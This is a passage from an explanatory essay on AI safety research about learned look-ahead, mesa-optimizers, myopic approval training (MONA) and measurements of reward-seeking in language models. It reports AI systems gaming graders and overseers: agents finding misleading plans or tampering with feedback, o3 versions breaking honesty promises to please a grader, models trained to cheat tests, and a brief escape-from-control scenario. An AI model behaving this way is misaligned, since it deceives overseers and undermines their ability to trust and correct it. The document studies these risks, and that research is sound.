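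The same thing can happen when an agent delegates. If it proposes setting up a company or a program to reach some target, the overseer may correctly predict success without knowing how the target will be reached. Filan concluded that the danger arises when the overseer foresees the good-looking result but not the bad route to it, and so approves the plan. An overseer who does not foresee the result will not reward the plan, and one who also sees the route will reject it. Lindner considered the dangerous case less likely than either of the other two, but accepted prediction markets as a plausible example and said the team had no general method for choosing safe approval signals.

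Internal look-ahead weakens Lindner's argument about small steps, which concerns what training rewards along the way. A network that has learned a general method for predicting an overseer's reactions could use it in a new situation to find a misleading plan that no training step rewarded. In the loan task, a language model learned to influence a judge through tone alone, but training rewarded that trick. Nobody has shown a MONA agent inventing such a trick without being rewarded for it, so the possibility remains an inference from how widely learned planning methods can generalize.

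Internal approval-direction, as Christiano imagined it, would stop an agent from even looking for misleading plans. Ordinary network training does not provide it, so designers have to rely on other protections. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps so small that no single one could do unacceptable damage, though they are unsure how small the steps would have to be for a far superhuman system.

Another protection is to collect the overseer's feedback separately from the action the agent takes, so that the agent does not benefit from tampering with the feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes this method and shows that it gives the agent the right incentives for a natural class of ways to corrupt the feedback. *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that the separation can never be complete, because an overseer has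 to learn something about an action to judge it. For example, an overseer has to read a book to judge it, and if the book is propaganda, reading it may persuade them.

### The claims that survive

The evidence for learned look-ahead does not undermine MONA's main claim. The proof concerns what training rewards, so it holds whatever the network computes, provided the ratings do not depend on real outcomes. Under that condition, training does not reward an agent for preparing a hack that would benefit it only in later steps. The experiments support this in three small settings, two of which had only two steps. The proof does not rule out that an agent acquires some other goal during training, a possibility that Farquhar, Lindner and Shah regard as a reasonable concern. It also does not address whether an internal planner has an objective of its own.

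Christiano's claim that the design fails gracefully holds for a careless or apathetic overseer, whose mistakes lead to poor work that others can notice. The claim is much less secure when an action can change the overseer's judgement, because better prediction then makes the failure more likely and harder to see.

A developer cannot conclude from such an agent's decision rule or training that it would not reason from consequences. Christiano left that question open. To support the claim, a developer has to examine the network, and DeepMind's chess transformer would be a good one to practise on. It gives each square its own token, so researchers could repeat the main patching experiment on it. They would enter the knight sacrifice as the candidate move and replace what the network stores at h4, where the rook lands two moves later. A large fall in the predicted rating would show that this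 prediction of approval depends on information about the square of a future move.

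## Whether learned look-ahead amounts to pursuing a goal

Many safety arguments concern networks that search for ways to achieve an objective of their own, which may differ from the one their developers trained them on. Finding look-ahead in a network is not enough to show that it is one of these. The usual definition of such networks comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

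### What makes a system an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as moves or plans, for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A chess engine that runs an explicit search is one example. The training process is another, since it searches through possible weights for those that reduce the network's error. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, from the Greek for "below", and its objective the *mesa-objective*.

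Programmers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, and training can produce any mesa-objective that leads to good scores on the training tasks. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors and red objects. If it learned to look for red things, it may navigate the new maze just as skilfully but go to a red object instead of a door.

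Behaviour alone does not make a system an optimizer in this sense. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search, and the person who designed it did the optimizing. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned alternatives such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*. On Dennett's account, a system has goals if treating it as having them helps predict what it does.

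To apply the definition, researchers have to find out whether a network compares options, represents an objective, and uses that objective to choose among the options. A network can look ahead without doing any of these things.

### Leela, the Sokoban agent and Claude

Leela probably weighs more than one line in some positions. Cruz found that information about two lines affects its choice, although the comparison may happen only at the output, where raising one move's probability lowers the others'. The nearest thing to a represented objective is Leela's estimate of who will win. But nobody has shown that the network uses this estimate to rank moves when choosing. In the forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, the estimate usually favours the winning move, yet the network plays a different one.

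Jenner did not expect to find a compact objective in Leela. In the post about his team's paper, Jenner points out that any search in Leela would be specific to chess and rely on many rules of thumb, so it could work without representing the aim of winning anywhere. For example, the network could favour lines that leave the enemy king without escape squares and lines that win a queen, without representing that both help to win the game.

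In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a plain network able to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. Networks have since learned to play well in a single forward pass, and researchers have found look-ahead in one of them, but not a tree search. The prediction was partly right, but strong play seems to need less internal search than Hubinger and colleagues expected.

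The Sokoban agent satisfies the first part of the definition most clearly, because two routes can compete inside it. It also represents the target squares, since its routes grow backward from them. But researchers have found no score attached to a route. The first route to connect tends to win, and it is usually the shortest, so the agent can favor short routes without measuring their length.

Whether the Sokoban agent has an explicit objective depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Its network represents where the boxes should go, but nobody has found a representation of the full training objective, which is to get every box onto a target in as few steps as possible. The agent also illustrates how hard it is to define search. *Searching for Search*, an essay on what internal search might look like, concludes that "we don't even know what 'search' is", and that the range of possible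 search algorithms is much wider than the usual examples suggest.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a couplet, it uses the rhyme sound as a criterion for candidate end words and the planned word as a target for the rest of the line. But when researchers intervened to make "green" the planned word in a poem where it does not rhyme, the model still wrote a line ending in "green". If the model kept checking whether its planned ending rhymed, it would have had reason to drop the word. This is only weak evidence that the model makes no such check, because the intervention may have been strong enough to override one.

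| System | Does it compare options? | Does it represent an objective? | Does the objective select among the options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | probably, but perhaps only at the output | an estimate of who will win, but no known compact objective | not shown; the estimate and the chosen move often disagree in forgotten puzzles |
| Sokoban agent | yes, two routes compete | the target squares, but no known score for routes | partly; routes must reach a target, and the first to connect usually wins |
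| Claude 3.5 Haiku, rhymes | two candidate words, with no comparison shown | the required sound | partly; the sound produces the candidates, but nobody knows how the model picks one |

None of the three clearly meets the whole definition. The Sokoban agent comes closest, which fits another prediction by Hubinger and colleagues. They expected networks that can store intermediate results between steps to become optimizers more easily, because such networks have more time to finish a computation.

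### Optimizing during training or at the moment of choice

A network may fail the definition because training has already done most of the optimizing. Millidge's distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* concerns when that work happens. A direct optimizer facing a situation *s* does its optimizing on the spot. If *U*(*s*, *a*) is the value of action *a*, it computes

*a* = argmax_a *U*(*s*, *a*),

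the action with the highest value. An amortized optimizer learns a function *f* with adjustable weights φ from examples of situations *s_i* and good actions *a_i*. Training looks for

φ = argmin_φ Σ_i error( *f*_φ(*s_i*), *a_i* ),

and the trained system then outputs *f*_φ(*s*). The value *U* may have helped to produce the examples, but the system does not calculate it when it acts.

With unlimited computation, the direct optimizer would find the best possible action, whereas the amortized one would find the best prediction of what its data would contain. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. The training data contains no such book, only people's guesses about what one would contain, so a better model would imitate those guesses more accurately.

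Millidge concludes that amortized systems are probably safer. Their behaviour in new situations should stay close to their earlier behaviour, sudden jumps in ability are less likely, and developers can influence them by choosing the data as well as the reward. The main remaining risk is that the learned function generalizes badly.

This limit is strictest for a system that imitates a fixed collection of text. Millidge also counts most reinforcement learning as amortized, but there the agent produces new data as it improves, so no existing collection limits it. A learned method can also work on problems beyond its training examples. The Sokoban agent, for example, could solve simple levels far larger than its training boards after researchers strengthened a few of its weights.

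Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain when training would build a method that optimizes at the moment of choice. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Let *P* be the total amount that training can apply, and *N* the number of different situations, each of which needs its own policy. The network can do *x* bits of optimizing for itself whenever it acts, but training has to spend *f*(*x*) to build that ability. The rest goes into tuning the network for each situation separately, so every situation receives

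(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With two situations, the best choice is *x* = 1, and tuning supplies 499.5 of the 500.5 bits that each situation receives. With 60 situations, the best choice is *x* = 30, and the network itself supplies 30 of the 31.7 bits. More varied training therefore favours mesa-optimizers. In this model, the situations have nothing in common, but chess positions have a lot in common. A heuristic learned in one game helps in thousands of others, which may be why Leela can rely on heuristics so much.

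Millidge adds that even if no single forward pass contains an optimizer, one could form across many passes, linked by the text a language model writes. Millidge regards written chain-of-thought reasoning as a very basic kind of direct optimization. A model can list three plans in its chain of thought, predict how each would turn out and choose the best. This would be consequentialist reasoning with the options, and perhaps the objective, written out in words. Researchers would miss it if they looked for a planner only within single passes.

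### A goal that someone could replace

If a network did have a separate objective and a general search process, safety researchers could replace the objective with one they chose. John Wentworth proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the network's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. They would then find the search process and connect it to that concept in place of its current objective. Developers would no longer have to worry about which mesa-objective training had produced, because they would set the objective themselves.

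Wentworth's plan assumes that networks contain usable versions of the relevant human concepts and that they use a search process that can take different goals. If the second assumption fails, Wentworth adds, the system may not be very dangerous. The plan also leaves open how to choose a good target, and Wentworth did not consider it robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that changing the goal would not be enough. A practical search cannot examine every plan, so it uses heuristics to choose which ones to consider. If a network generates ten plans and picks the best, most of the work is in generating the ten, and the heuristics for generating them may suit only the old goal. Another commenter gave the example of changing Stockfish's goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible. The search procedure would still run, but its rules for recognizing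 promising moves would favor the wrong ones, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination. People also often take on unfamiliar tasks, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, which suggests they have a search process that accepts new goals. The commenter who raised the first objection came to find Wentworth's design plausible, but still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training and search to play only a minor part.

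Jenner thought it "quite unlikely" that Leela contains a retargetable search, meaning one that could be directed at a different goal, though the team did not look for one. In this respect, Leela looks more like Stockfish than like a person. The team had not steered Leela from one planned move to another, and redirecting it towards a different goal would be harder.

Steering worked much better in the other two systems. When researchers gave the Sokoban agent a new route or Haiku a new last word, the network usually filled in the missing steps by itself, as a retargeted search would. But the researchers replaced only part of a plan and did not change how the network selects plans. The Sokoban agent still pushed boxes onto targets, and Haiku still wrote a poem.

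For a closer test in Sokoban, researchers could mark an empty square as a target inside the network without changing the board. If the agent then built routes to that square in many new levels, that would show that they can replace the target it represents, but the change would only give the boxes a new destination. To make the agent trap every box in a corner, or ignore the boxes and visit every square, researchers would probably have to change the weights that extend routes and order the pushes.

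### Does the danger depend on the mechanism?

Jenner considers the Leela results interesting as science but "only mildly useful for AI safety". The usual worries about learned search concern networks with a compact objective or a general-purpose search, and Jenner expected neither in Leela. Jenner also told Filan that the team chose its definition of look-ahead mainly because they could show that Leela met it, not because they had worked out which kinds of planning would be dangerous. Chess is also unusually tidy, and planning in a language model may look quite different. Jenner's assessment seems right for Leela, but it does not apply in the same way to the Sokoban agent, because the finding that reward alone can produce a planner is directly relevant to how developers train other systems.

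Other researchers think the internal mechanism matters less than its effects. *Defining optimization*, an undated research page, says the danger of powerful AI "routes through their ability to strongly optimize their environment". On this view, a system that keeps bringing about a bad outcome despite obstacles is dangerous whether it uses a tree search or a million rules of thumb.

The definition of a mesa-optimizer may be too narrow. Hubinger and colleagues use humans as their main example, but nobody has located an explicit objective in the human brain that people search for ways to maximize. A strict reading might therefore exclude humans, the only beings known to carry out complicated plans in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote. They are mainly worried about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and are unsure whether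 search is necessary or sufficient for that.

A third position is that a collection of heuristics is safer than a planner because it stops working outside familiar conditions. Millidge's account of amortized systems supports this, as does Wentworth's remark about systems without a retargetable search. Escaping human control, for example, would take many steps that the system had never practised. A planner could work out each step as it came, but heuristics tuned to ordinary tasks would probably fail at one of them.

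But heuristics do not always fail completely. One well-known game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. It could still get through the level when running right no longer served its designers' purpose. The range of conditions covered in training also matters. A chess network is trained only on chess, whereas a language model's training covers much of what people have written about, including deception, hacking and politics. Heuristics learned from such broad training might work in a wide range of situations before they failed.

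The mechanism therefore matters mainly because it helps predict how far a system's competence will extend when its aim is wrong. A general planner would stay competent in a wider range of situations than a set of heuristics that performs about as well on the training tasks. Researchers can also study the aim directly by creating situations in which two possible aims lead to different actions.

### Models that side with their grader

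Reinforcement learning for language models often relies on a *grader*, an automated process that scores the model's answers. A *reward-seeking* model represents the grader and acts on its predictions of what the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves like one that follows the developers' wishes, much as looking for doors and looking for red things produced the same behavior in the maze.

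To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the alternative, while in the other copy's documents the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants and not how AI models behave, so the models have no behaviour to copy. If *R* is the rate at which a copy uses the style, the measure is

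gap = log odds of *R* (grader prefers the style) − log odds of *R* (users prefer it).

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. An earlier version of the method described only one party's preference, and it failed because models inferred that the other parties would want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues tested the two-party version on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. In short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

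They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other pairs of parties changed little. In another experiment, the model had to break an explicit promise of honesty in order to finish a task:

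| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks it if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In the early version, both sets of documents made the model break fewer promises, probably because they drew its attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

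This is better evidence of a general aim than anything in the chess or rhyme experiments. A new belief about the grader changed what the model did, although nobody had rewarded it for the change, and the effect appeared in areas as different as coding style and honesty. But the method doesn't examine the network's internals. A model could use double quotation marks because the grader likes them just by recalling that preference and complying, without looking ahead.

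Planning would matter more if the model sought approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its own objectives. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish such a model from one that values approval for its own sake.

The pattern may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One replication can't show whether the different result comes from the model, the amount of training or the kind of task.

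Reinforcement learning might encourage reward-seeking because seeking reward works in many different tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

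Suppose training includes 10,000 successful attempts. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each local trick is reinforced ten times, while the strategy of working out what the grader checks could be reinforced all 10,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion about an earlier toy model, in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start.

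Hubinger and colleagues made a similar argument about internal search, which also becomes more useful as the number of situations grows. Varied training could therefore favour both planning and reward-seeking, but the growth of one is not evidence of the other. Apollo Research's framework describes how common a trait becomes, whatever mechanism in the network produces it.

Højmark and colleagues cite the closest evidence from inside a network, a result from Anthropic. During the training of Claude Fable 5, steering the model against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. The model was therefore using that representation, but it may have been only a cue for certain habits. To show that the model plans for the grader's approval, researchers would have to find that it predicts the grader's reaction to several possible answers and uses those predictions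 to choose among them.
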